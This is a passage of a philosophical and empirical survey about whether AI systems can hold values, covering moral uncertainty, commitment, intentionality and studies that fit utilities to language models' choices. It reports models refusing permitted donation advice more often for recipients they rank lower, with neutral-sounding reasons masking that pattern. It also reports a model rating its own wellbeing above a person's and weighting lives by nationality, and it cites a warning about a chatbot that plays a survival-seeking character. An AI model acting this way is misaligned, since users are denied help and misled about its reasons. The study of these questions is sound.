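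Hard choices would remain even if everyone agreed. Wang points out that a panel of experts could agree, with complete certainty, that several ways of weighing fairness against efficiency are permissible, and still have no best option.

### Uncertainty about the right moral theory

An official who decides alone may know all the medical facts and still be unsure which moral theory is right. She may have a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 in a theory on which only total benefit counts, and 0.4 in one on which fairness to the villages comes first. Each theory gives points to two programmes:

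| | Total benefit (credence 0.6) | Fairness (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 10 | 0 |
| Clinics | 0 | 10 |

A natural proposal is to multiply each theory's points by her credence in it and choose the highest total. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of this in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The screening gets 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the clinics get 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should fund the screening.

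This assumes that a point means the same amount on both theories. If a fairness point is worth two total-benefit points, the clinics score 0.4 × 20 = 8 and win. They win whenever a fairness point is worth more than 1.5 total-benefit points. Neither theory includes a way to convert its points into the other's, and their units are as arbitrary as those of any utility function.

One way to create a common scale is to adjust each theory's points so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same for every theory. Adding an option can then change the result, as in the Borda count. For example, adding a programme that is disastrous for fairness but average for total benefit shrinks the fairness gap between the clinics and the screening on this scale. Some philosophers prefer to equalise how widely each theory's points are spread across all the options, but this also depends on which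 options are included.

Even with a common scale, a very unlikely theory can dominate the calculation. If she gives a credence of 0.001 to a theory on which the bill fund is worth a million points, the fund gets 1,000 points from that theory alone.

She could avoid comparing points by following whichever theory she finds most probable. But this ignores how much is at stake under each theory. A theory with a credence of 0.51 would decide the choice even if the stakes were trivial according to that theory and catastrophic according to the other. The result also depends on how she counts theories. If she splits the total-benefit theory into two versions with credences of 0.3 each, fairness becomes her most probable theory, even though she is no more confident in it than before.

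The philosopher Nick Bostrom has also proposed imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable we think it is. The delegates bargain over many decisions, so the delegates for fairness might give way on screening in exchange for a rural hospital. This gives less probable theories some influence, but the result depends on the rules for bargaining and voting, which someone has to choose.

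A few philosophers hold that people should simply do what the true moral theory requires. They may be correct about what is right, but their view gives no procedure to an official or machine that doesn't know which theory is true.

### Picking and committing

Any system can break a deadlock by drawing a random number. This is called picking, and it suits cases where any option will do. Wang thinks picking is fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Chang disagrees, arguing in *Human in the Loop!* that the fact that two options are on a par never justifies tossing a coin between them, though an outside reason such as lack of time might.

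Committing to an option is supposed to change which option is better. In Chang's view, someone who commits to music gives herself a new reason to choose it. Kozlovski compares people in ordinary decisions to detectives looking for the right answer, and people in hard choices to authors writing the next line of their own lives.

A commitment is hard to tell from an arbitrary pick at the moment of choice. Chang argues in a draft that reasons can't guide a commitment, since they have run out. The difference shows later. A person who has committed to music has reason to turn down a slightly better accounting job next year, while someone who tossed a coin is no more attached to music than before. But a machine could reproduce this pattern by picking at random, storing the result as a rule and applying it consistently.

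Wang would not count this as resolving a hard choice, which requires an agent to come to prefer one option by deliberating and revising its own aims. Some systems can already modify their reward functions to a limited extent, but only within learning procedures that people designed for human purposes. Wang argues that people usually don't revise their aims to serve a higher authority's purposes. In some cases the difference is one of degree, since a soldier or a novice monk may revise his priorities under instruction. Whether a machine's stored rule could ever be its own commitment depends on what it takes for a machine to have values.

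Even a machine that could commit for itself could not commit to a career on someone else's behalf, any more than that person's sister could. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), the interviewer suggested that AI would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang compared AI to well-meaning parents who choose their child's profession, city and spouse. Each choice may be reasonable, but the child ends up living the life the parents wanted. This is a good reason for a system to describe the options in a personal choice and leave the decision to the person.

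The argument is weaker for public decisions. A hiring committee can commit a firm to productivity even though the firm is not a person, and an official with the authority can settle a ministry's policy. If institutions can commit through representatives, defenders of the argument must explain why a machine could never be one. Part of the answer may be that a representative has to be answerable for the commitment, and part concerns who has the democratic authority to make it.

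AI systems cannot always return every hard choice to people. A self-driving car may face many on a single journey, and Wang notes that handing each one to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. Chang accepts that her framework would be too slow for some uses, and suggests that a system could skip hard choices with little effect on the result.

People can also commit to a rule in advance. Wang describes a study of how far a donated liver should travel. Wider sharing gives sicker patients a better chance wherever they live, but the longer journey can damage the organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules, discarded those that were worse than another on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once the policymakers choose a rule, a computer can rank the patients as soon as a liver becomes available. The policymakers therefore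 decide how much weight to give equality between regions before they know which patients will gain or lose, and they can revise the rule if they are not prepared to defend its results.

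## What it would take for an AI to have values

Whether a machine's stored rule could ever be its own commitment depends on what it means for a machine to have values. People use "have" for at least three relations between a system and a value:

- *Embedded.* The makers designed the system so that using it tends to promote or respect the value.
- *Represented.* Something inside the system stands for the value and affects what the system computes.
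- *Held.* The value is the system's own, as fairness may be a minister's own value and not just her ministry's policy.

A system can have a value in one sense and lack it in another:

| System and value | Embedded | Represented | Held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machine (honesty) | Yes | No | No |
| Program that ranks fairness above total health (fairness) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language model trained on written principles (fairness) | Yes, if the training worked | Probably | Disputed |

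A cash machine shows correct balances because its makers designed it to, but nothing inside it represents honesty. A language model, by contrast, may represent values that nobody designed into it. To continue a gangster's speech in a novel, it needs some representation of loyalty and revenge, even if its developers didn't want it to promote either.

### Whether technology is neutral

Oxford University Press's *The Ethics of Artifacts* describes the common-sense view as holding that technological objects are neutral means to an end. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that objects embody their designers' values. In his best-known example, the planner Robert Moses had bridges on Long Island built too low for buses, which kept poorer and Black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Scholars have since questioned the story, but a bridge like that would exclude people whatever its later users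 intended.

The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave two arguments in 2014 that technology is value-neutral, and Swoboda and Lauwaert reply to both in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024). Pitt argued that people can perceive only matter in an object, not values. Swoboda and Lauwaert answer that hardly anyone claims otherwise, and that a design carries a value if the design itself gives good reason to expect results in line with that value. Pitt also argued that a value is someone's endorsement of a state of affairs, which motivates action, and that a bridge neither endorses nor decides anything. Swoboda and Lauwaert accept this about bridges but not about AI agents, which have goals, rank their options and act to bring about the state they rank highest.

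They support their case with experiments that Pan and colleagues published in 2023. AI agents played MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventure games in which the player chooses among written actions. In one scene, a hunter who has come to kill the player briefly turns away, and the player can shoot him, grab his rifle or kick his legs from under him. An agent trained only to collect achievements has an incentive to shoot, because eliminating the hunter counts as an achievement.

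The researchers gave some agents an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on people's everyday moral judgements, which scores how immoral each action is. A higher score lowers the reward that the agent expects from the action. Suppose shooting has an expected reward of 8 and an immorality score of 2, while grabbing the rifle has a reward of 5 and a score of −1. If each point of immorality costs w points of reward, the totals are:

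shoot: 8 − 2w

grab the rifle: 5 + w

The agent favours shooting if w is below 1 and grabbing the rifle if w is above 1. It represents something like morality, but its designers decided how much winning it should give up to act morally.

The agent with a conscience behaved better than the one without in 10 of 13 categories of wrongdoing, and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. The researchers also told a version of GPT-4 to be altruistic, honest and humble. Its conduct improved in every category except deception, where it was slightly worse. The best-behaved agent was one they had also told to ignore the achievements.

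The experiments are good evidence that developers can embed moral values in an agent and that the agent can use a representation of them. They are weaker evidence against Pitt's view that objects hold no values. Anyone could delete the paragraph that instructed GPT-4 to be good, and having a goal is not obviously the same as endorsing it, since a chess engine pursues checkmate without approving of it. Swoboda and Lauwaert do not claim that AI agents are full ethical agents like people. An AI agent could be both "neutral" in Pitt's sense and "value-laden" in theirs, which means that a system can have embedded and represented values.

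Some philosophers of technology reject even the idea that values can be embedded in technology. They define values as what people consider important, and argue that code can't contain that. One of their examples is a 2019 study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, in which a social network showed a gender-neutral advertisement for science and engineering jobs to fewer women than men. Nothing in the code favoured men. The network auctioned its advertising space, and other advertisers bid more to reach young women, so showing them the job advertisement cost more. The bias came from the code, the bidders and the market together.

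These critics also discuss Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defence system. Suppose its designers embedded the value of protecting Israeli lives in it, and Hamas then found a way to get rockets through. The critics ask whether the system would have lost that value, even though its code had not changed. A defender of embedding can reply that it would still have the value, just as a lock is still a security device after a burglar learns to pick it.

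But the critics are right that code alone doesn't show which values a system embeds. The makers of the hospital algorithm meant it to find patients who needed help, but it put Black patients at a disadvantage. Philosophers disagree about whether an unintended effect like this can count as an embedded value.

People who deny that AI holds values often accept that it can have them in another sense. In the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, the philosopher Sanwoolu says that acting like a moral agent doesn't make an AI system one. But she argues that a language model can form maxims (Kant's term for the principles behind actions) that take account of morally relevant facts.

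### Keshet's argument about responsibility

One reason for doubting that AI systems hold values is that they don't seem to be responsible for what they do. Joseph Keshet, in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), sets out an argument about responsibility in language models:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
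3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action, so they lack this free will.
5. Therefore, language models are not morally responsible for anything.

A person who deliberately deceives someone is committed to a course of action, however bad, and can answer for it. People don't normally blame someone who injures a bystander during an epileptic seizure, because he has made no such commitment.

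Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something. A state's intentionality is intrinsic if the state means something to whoever has it, and derived if the meaning comes from other people's interpretation. A belief that there is a dog in the yard means something to the person who holds it, so that person is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is faulty rather than mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Self-attributed action is the ability to regard an action as one's own, and to stand by it or disown it.

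Keshet argues that language models lack both capacities. They learn statistical regularities in text, and he agrees with the philosopher John Searle that processing symbols by rules isn't understanding. In his view, a model trained only on text has no experience that connects its words to the world, and models that also process images or sound often rely too heavily on text and make things up. He also argues that a model has no unified point of view from which it could endorse or reject what it writes.

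He also argues that the randomness in a model's replies is not choice. A network gives each possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is a setting called temperature. Suppose the health authority's system is about to name a programme, with a score of 2 for "clinics" and 1 for "screening". At a temperature of 1, it names the clinics 73 per cent of the time. At 0.5, it names them 88 per cent of the time, and the figure approaches 100 per cent as the temperature approaches zero. An operator can therefore change how often the system recommends the screening without changing anything the network has computed about the programmes.

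Keshet is right that such a draw is not a choice. But the system may still make choices, because the network computes the scores before the draw. If anything in the system amounts to weighing fairness against total health, it happens in that computation.

### Whether the premises hold

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would reject the idea that commitment needs intrinsic intentionality. He described the intentional stance, a strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. For example, a player can predict a chess computer's moves by assuming it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett thought that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really has beliefs and desires, in the only sense in which anything does.

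Keshet replies that the stance shows how people model a system, not whether its states mean anything to it. People do attribute minds too easily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people watched a film of moving triangles and circles and saw pursuit, conflict and fear. But Dennett's test is stricter than a first impression, because the attribution has to keep predicting what the system does in new situations.

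Dennett also argued that human intentionality is derived. He imagined someone who wants to live until the 25th century and builds a robot to look after the capsule she will hibernate in. The robot's goals derive from hers, however cleverly it pursues them. Natural selection shaped people in ways that helped their genes survive, so on Dennett's view human goals are derived too. If he is right, Keshet's second premise requires something that nobody has. A defender of Keshet can reply that natural selection has no purposes and interprets nothing, so people had no one to derive their meanings from.

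Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, just as a mousetrap is anything that catches mice. Keshet objects that a system could match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. But functionalists also care about what happens between input and output, so they would ask whether some state inside the model plays the causal role of a belief or a value. Researchers can investigate this. Keshet adds that no functional organisation is enough without intrinsic meaning. Functionalists deny this, so he needs a further argument to persuade them.

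Compatibilists think that an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it. *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* lists two conditions for responsibility: the agent must be able to choose whether to act, and must be aware of the action's moral implications. Some sceptics argue that nobody has the freedom that responsibility requires. If they are right, free will can't distinguish people from machines.

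Keshet accepts the compatibilist view of freedom but says that language models do not qualify, because statistical correlations rather than reasons govern their behaviour. Yet a system may follow statistical correlations and also respond to reasons, just as a doctor's neurons follow physical laws while she weighs the reasons for an operation. Many compatibilists ask whether someone would act differently if the reasons were different. The authority's officials could test this by telling their system that every village already has a doctor, and by listing the same three programmes in a new order. A system that responds to reasons should reconsider the clinics after the news about doctors and ignore the new order. Order did affect GPT-5's choices between patients, although those patients had equal medical claims.

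Keshet also responds to the point that models write sophisticated moral arguments. He says a model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, and a model that has both passages in its input can often point out the conflict. But its conclusion is usually lost when the conversation ends, unless the software saves it. A commitment has to last, so the lack of lasting memory is an obstacle to having one, though engineers can partly remove it.

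Keshet says that models learn to predict the next token of existing text and that sampling happens only after training. This is true of pre-training, but it leaves out an important stage, reinforcement learning, which trains a model on replies or actions it has sampled, by making the high-scoring ones more likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) notes that software can use feedback on an agent's actions to adapt its behaviour in this way. The score can also depend on facts, such as whether a program the model wrote works, and not just on how people use language.

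A description based only on predicting text therefore doesn't fit many current models. But Keshet's conclusion could still be right, because developers choose what to reward, and a model could learn to write working programs without caring whether they work.

### Values without responsibility

Language models might hold values even if Keshet is right that they aren't responsible for anything. A three-year-old may care about her brother and protest when someone treats him unfairly, though nobody holds her responsible as they would an adult. A dog may protect its owner at risk to itself. Both seem to treat something as worth protecting, though perhaps neither can bear a commitment in Keshet's sense.

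Some philosophers would say that the child and the dog have only desires. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it to act. He counted all very young children and non-human animals as wantons. Gary Watson argued in 1975 that to value something is to judge it worthwhile, which is more than wanting it. If so, a language model would need to assess its own standards before it could hold values. It might not need to if caring the way a dog does is enough.

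The claim about intrinsic intentionality matters on either view, because if nothing a model computes means anything to it, the villagers' health can't matter to it either. As an argument that models don't hold values, Keshet's case therefore depends mostly on this claim, which Dennett and the functionalists dispute.

### The history of a decision

In Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI*, the philosopher Martin Peterson says that AI can produce the same decisions as people, "but the causal history of those decisions differs in important ways". On his view, AI lacks free will and can't make truly moral choices, so any blame belongs to its developers or users. He doesn't say in the article which differences matter.

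How someone came to hold a value seems to affect whether it is their own. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined two colleagues, Ann and Beth. Ann has worked hard for years and has shaped her own priorities. Beth is more easygoing, until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's priorities overnight. The two now make similar decisions, but many people would say that only Ann's priorities are her own and that Beth's are not. An AI's post-training looks more like what happened to Beth than like the years Ann spent shaping her priorities.

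The comparison is imperfect because brainwashing overrode values Beth already had, while a new language model may have none to override. In this respect the model is more like a small child, who doesn't choose her upbringing either. Perhaps Ann's priorities are her own because she has examined and revised them. A machine could in principle do the same over years of use. Peterson's argument would then count against today's systems but not every possible machine.

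The title of a 2026 paper by Peterson calls nuclear weapons "morally neutral means", yet he says that developers can align AI with fairness and safety. These views are consistent if he means that technology holds no values of its own but people can embed values in it.

### The case that language models have minds

Interpretationists, including Dennett, hold that a system has a belief or desire if attributing it explains the system's behaviour well. Representationalists also require the right kind of internal states. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) considers whether language models have the representations and dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

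They apply four types of theory about what it takes for an internal state to represent something, such as rain:

- *Informational.* The state carries information about whether it is raining.
- *Causal.* Rain causes the state in the right way.
- *Structural.* The relations among the system's states match the relations among kinds of weather.
- *Teleosemantic.* The state has the function of tracking rain, because of evolution or learning.

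Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of all four. One example of the evidence is an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello using only lists of earlier moves. They could work out where the pieces were from the network's internal activity, although they had never shown it a board. When they altered this activity to match a different position, the network mostly predicted moves that were legal in that position, so it was using the information about the board to make its predictions.

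Researchers could look for fairness in a similar way. If they found a state that seemed to stand for fairness, and changing it changed which programme the model recommended, they would have good evidence that the model represents fairness, but they would not yet have shown that it holds fairness as a value.

Goldstein and Levinstein think it is an open question whether language models have robust dispositions to act. If "it cares about fairness" predicted how a model would distribute clinics, school places and flood defences, and how it would respond to someone who wanted to ignore the villages, an interpretationist would have a good reason to say that the model values fairness. But if we need a different value to explain the model's reply each time the request is reworded, attributing values to it explains very little.

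Fluent conversation is not enough to settle whether an AI has values. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of talking to an agent soon disappears with Weizenbaum's ELIZA but survives long exchanges with modern models. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more consistent performance could simply strengthen the illusion.

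### Characters without an author

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, offers a reason why a language model might have no single set of values. He and two colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, or several possible characters at once. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot can answer without having settled on any object. If the user gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point in the conversation, the chatbot may name a different object each time, and each may fit all its earlier replies.

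The same may be true of values. The health authority's request may have led the model to play a fair-minded adviser who would choose the clinics. If the officials had asked for a strict accountant's view, it might have played someone who would choose the screening. A human actor who plays both parts has values of his own apart from the roles, but on Shanahan's view the model has no such self behind its characters.

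But post-training makes one character, the helpful assistant, far more likely than the others. If that character behaves consistently in nearly every conversation, it may make sense to attribute values to the character even if the network has none. Shanahan and his colleagues warn that even a chatbot that is only playing a character who wants to survive could do real damage if it had access to tools such as email.

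Whether an AI has values also depends on what counts as the system. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent based on a language model as the model plus a "harness", the code that writes its prompts, runs its tools and tracks its state. A harness that saved the assistant's decisions and returned them to the model in later conversations could make the whole agent more consistent than the model alone. An interpretationist might then attribute values to the agent but not to the model.

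### Caring and consciousness

Some philosophers think that consistent conduct would still not be enough, because nothing matters to a machine. In 1979 John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with AI is that computers don't give a damn. Enactivists can explain this by saying that things matter to an organism because it has to keep itself alive, so food is good for it and poison is bad. A language model loses nothing if it gives the health authority bad advice. In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that would have to keep their own vulnerable bodies in working order. It is less clear whether a software agent that had to earn the money for its own computing would have enough at stake.

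Others think consciousness is essential. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* argues that it seems irrational to praise or blame something that isn't conscious, because praise and blame make sense only for beings that can feel states like pride and shame. This argument, too, is about responsibility, but one could extend it to values by arguing that caring about the villagers partly means feeling something when they suffer. An opponent could point out that people keep their values in dreamless sleep, and that a severely depressed mother may feel almost nothing and still put her children first. The reply may be that the sleeper and the mother have both had such feelings before, while a machine perhaps never has.

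The philosopher Timothy Schroeder argued in 2004 that to want something is for the brain to treat it as a reward and learn from it. By this standard, training a machine by reinforcement learning might bring it closer to wanting things than training it to predict text. But many models stop learning in this way when their developers release them, and it would be odd if that ended any wants they had.

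A model's statements about its feelings are weak evidence that it has them, because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing, and developers may train it to describe itself in a particular way. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed looking at how systems work. They took 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness, including the ability to learn from feedback and respond flexibly to competing goals. They concluded that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one. Their method assumes that the right computations could be enough for consciousness, so a system with every indicator would not persuade someone who thinks that feeling requires a living body.

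Conduct is easier to study than feeling. Researchers can test whether a model's choices stay consistent, and whether it will give something up for what it appears to value, without first deciding whether it feels anything.

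## Tests of whether language models have preferences that guide them

Researchers usually look for preferences in a language model by making it choose between pairs of outcomes thousands of times and checking whether its choices form a consistent ranking. Even a perfectly consistent ranking may have no effect on anything else the model does, so later experiments tested whether such rankings are also reflected in a model's advice, the quality of its work and how it plays games.

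### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. For each pair they tested, they asked the model which outcome it would prefer and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the question, because a model often gives different answers to the same question.

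The result for each pair is a percentage. To turn the percentages into utilities, they used an approach that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who assumed in the 1920s that how much a person likes something varies a little from one moment to the next. Each outcome gets a mean utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how far its utility tends to stray from that mean. The chance that the model chooses x over y is then

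P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, so it turns any number into a probability, and Φ(0) is one half. Suppose x has a mean of 0.92, y has a mean of 0.31 and both have a variance of 0.5. The gap between the means is 0.61, and dividing it by the square root of the summed variances, which is 1, leaves it at 0.61. The model should therefore choose x in Φ(0.61), or about 73 per cent, of trials. If both variances were 2, the same gap would give 62 per cent.

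A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the model's answers. The search will always find some numbers, so the test is how well they fit the answers. They would fit badly if a model usually preferred the parrot to $5,000, $5,000 to a coffee mug, and the mug to the parrot.

More capable models formed fewer cycles like this. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if each answer were a coin toss. The fitted utilities also matched more capable models' answers more closely.

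The researchers then asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. More capable models came closer to valuing each lottery at its expected utility, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028 was roughly the weighted average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning.

In another test, the models answered open-ended questions, such as which one painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. But the painting question was still hypothetical, and all 23 models date from early 2025 or before.

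### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities to work out how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. For each country, they fitted a curve to the utility of N lives:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Suppose a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first. One life in the first country then has the same utility as about 10 (e^2.3) lives in the second. They report roughly this rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o, with one Japanese life equal to ten American lives. By the same method, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They add that the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

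These rates depend heavily on the slope a. If a were 0.5 for both countries, the same gap in b would give a rate of about 100 to 1. When a is low, the model's answers hardly depend on the number of people, so a modest lean towards one country produces an enormous exchange rate. In the comparison of named individuals' wellbeing, one rate was 6.4 × 10²¹, which is hard to interpret as a trade-off the model makes. The rates are better evidence of which way a model leans than of how far it leans.

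The method also forces the model to choose, so it cannot reply that two outcomes are on a par or that it has no view. If it always picks whichever outcome comes first, averaging over the two orders gives 50 per cent, which the formula treats as indifference.

A more basic objection is that the question asks the model only to state a preference, not to act on it. A woman may say in a survey that she would rather see a cure for malaria than a new football stadium, then spend her savings on a season ticket. Similarly, a model's reply of "A" to a question about the state of the world may not predict what it will advise a health authority to fund, or how well it will carry out the work.

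### Changing an option by degrees

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests whether a model's preferences extend to slightly different options. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

The researchers took outcomes from the list used in *Utility Engineering* and turned each into a ladder of seven steps. The original outcome is the fourth step, and the others have less or more of whatever makes it good. For example, a ladder about debt could run from a ruinous debt to a trivial one. They compared every step of 100 ladders with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, which came to about 420,000 questions per model.

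Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates. The curve passes the main test, called strict monotonicity, if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. If a model chooses the fourth step in 10 of 20 trials and the fifth in 9, the whole curve fails.

The table shows the results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without "reasoning", in which the model works through a question in writing before answering. The last two columns use a less strict test, which requires only a statistically significant trend in the model's choices along the ladder.

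| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Curves that never fall, reasoning on | Curves with a trend, reasoning off | Curves with a trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Reasoning raised the strict score at every size of GPT-5.4. Size had no consistent effect, since Mini did better than the larger standard model. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model from Meta, scored 60.0 per cent without reasoning, slightly higher than the standard GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. These results count against the claim in *Utility Engineering* that coherence grows with scale. The benefit of reasoning is less certain outside the GPT-5.4 family. With reasoning, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 rose only from 76.0 to 80.1 per cent, and GLM-4.5, a Chinese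 model, fell from 79.5 to 70.7.

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that current models are much less coherent than earlier work suggested. Across 16 combinations of model and setting, an average of only 59.5 per cent of curves never fell. But 77.2 per cent showed a significant trend, and the nearest never-falling curve matched the win rates closely, with an average fit of 0.93 out of 1. For about 95 per cent of ladders, knowing the step also helped to predict choices the researchers had held back.

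The strict scores therefore look worse than they are. If each of the six moves up a ladder had an independent 5 per cent chance of a fall, about 74 per cent of curves would pass, which is Mini's score with reasoning. Nano's 25 per cent without reasoning corresponds to a much higher rate, about one fall in every five moves. A fall can also be consistent with Thurstone's formula, because a higher step can have a higher mean utility but also a higher variance, which pulls its win rate back towards one half.

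A model can also pass the strict test with a flat curve. If it rejected every step of a ladder in favour of the fixed statement, it would get full marks without responding to the ladder. This can be sensible, since someone might prefer a coffee mug to any amount of debt, but it means that a high score doesn't necessarily show that a model tracks how good an option is. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest strict score, yet its average win rates stayed notably flat, and only 58.0 per cent of its curves showed a trend. In the table, reasoning raises the strict scores but lowers the share of curves with a trend, so some of the apparent gain in coherence may come from answers that vary less with the options.

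Models also built much of the test. Opus 4.6 identified the feature to vary and wrote the steps, human reviewers picked out 35 ladders for revision, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 audited the results. The researchers kept only ladders that GPT-5.5 put in the intended order. If two neighbouring steps barely differ, a fall in the win rate may come from a flaw in the ladder. There is some evidence against this explanation. When the standard GPT-5.4 compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it picked the intended one 99.0 per cent of the time, even without reasoning. But when it compared the steps with outside statements, its choices often didn't follow that order.

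Ajayi and colleagues found that models were least coherent on religion and personal freedom, and most coherent on life and species. They suggest this is because models reproduce disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but the test had only one ladder on religion, three on personal freedom and four on life and species.

### Preferences and advice

If a health authority uses a model as an adviser, the model's advice is the conduct that matters. Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether a model's preferences in one conversation predict its advice in another (*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, 2026). They used 72 possible donation recipients and five models from two unnamed companies.

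They first measured each model's preferences by asking it to choose one recipient from each of the 2,556 pairs, and separately to rank 36 of the recipients. The two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.91 in every model, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

In new conversations, a simulated user then asked each model which of two recipients to donate to. Although nobody had told the models to act on their preferences, the ranking implied by each model's advice matched its own preferences almost perfectly, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among the 36 recipients, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

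However, the two questions are very similar. If a model judges one charity more effective, it may name that charity both when asked what it prefers and when asked where a user should donate. The researchers also think that describing the decision as subjective in the request for advice may have implicitly permitted the models to follow their own preferences. Even so, the experiment shows that forced choices can predict real recommendations on the same subject.

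The models often refused to give advice unless the researchers used techniques to get an answer. All five refused more often when they had ranked the recipients lower. The reasons they gave also changed with the ranking. Three models called donating a personal decision in 51 to 61 per cent of refusals when the recipients were in the least preferred quarter, and in 96 to 99 per cent when they were in the most preferred quarter. Appeals to neutrality fell from 27–30 per cent to 1–2 per cent. A user who saw only one refusal could not notice this pattern.

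### Preferences and effort

Slama and colleagues also tested whether models do better work for recipients they prefer. They gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win the user money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for preferred recipients, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

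The researchers then tried 69 harder tasks, including cyber-security challenges, in which the models used software tools. They found no significant effect, but they tested only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do after deliberating about a goal. However, *Value Leakage* (2026), which used a related measure, reports that how long models persist in a task that leads to a donation depends on who will receive it.

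Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed a more direct test of effort. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices about saving people of different religions and nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices that were not used to fit them. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a first-person account of the experiment, the rankings were mostly sensible, with elephants above cockroaches and more lives above fewer. But they placed people from sub-Saharan Africa well above those from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims well above Christians.

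The models then entered imaginary competitions. They wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, and reports on technical failures, and they translated text from Chinese into English. The researchers told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. Each model did every task once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without knowing which outcome each was written for.

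If the rankings worked as incentives, the pieces for preferred outcomes should have won clearly more than half of the comparisons. They won 51.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6, which is consistent with no effect. Zhou and Ackerman also looked at each of the 28 combinations of model and task and found no reliable improvement in any.

The test could detect when models produced better work. In another comparison, the researchers added a strong appeal for good performance to the end of one of two identical requests. Work done after the appeal won 76.8 per cent of comparisons overall, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 cells. Telling a model that it was a "world-class" essayist or translator, instead of a "skilled" one, also improved its work, which won 61.2 per cent of comparisons.

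The appeal had a strong effect, which suggests that the models hadn't already been doing their best and that an incentive could have improved their essays. Larger differences in utility didn't improve the essays either, and the models wrote no better when they could save 1,000 people than when nothing was at stake. Letting them reason before writing made no difference.

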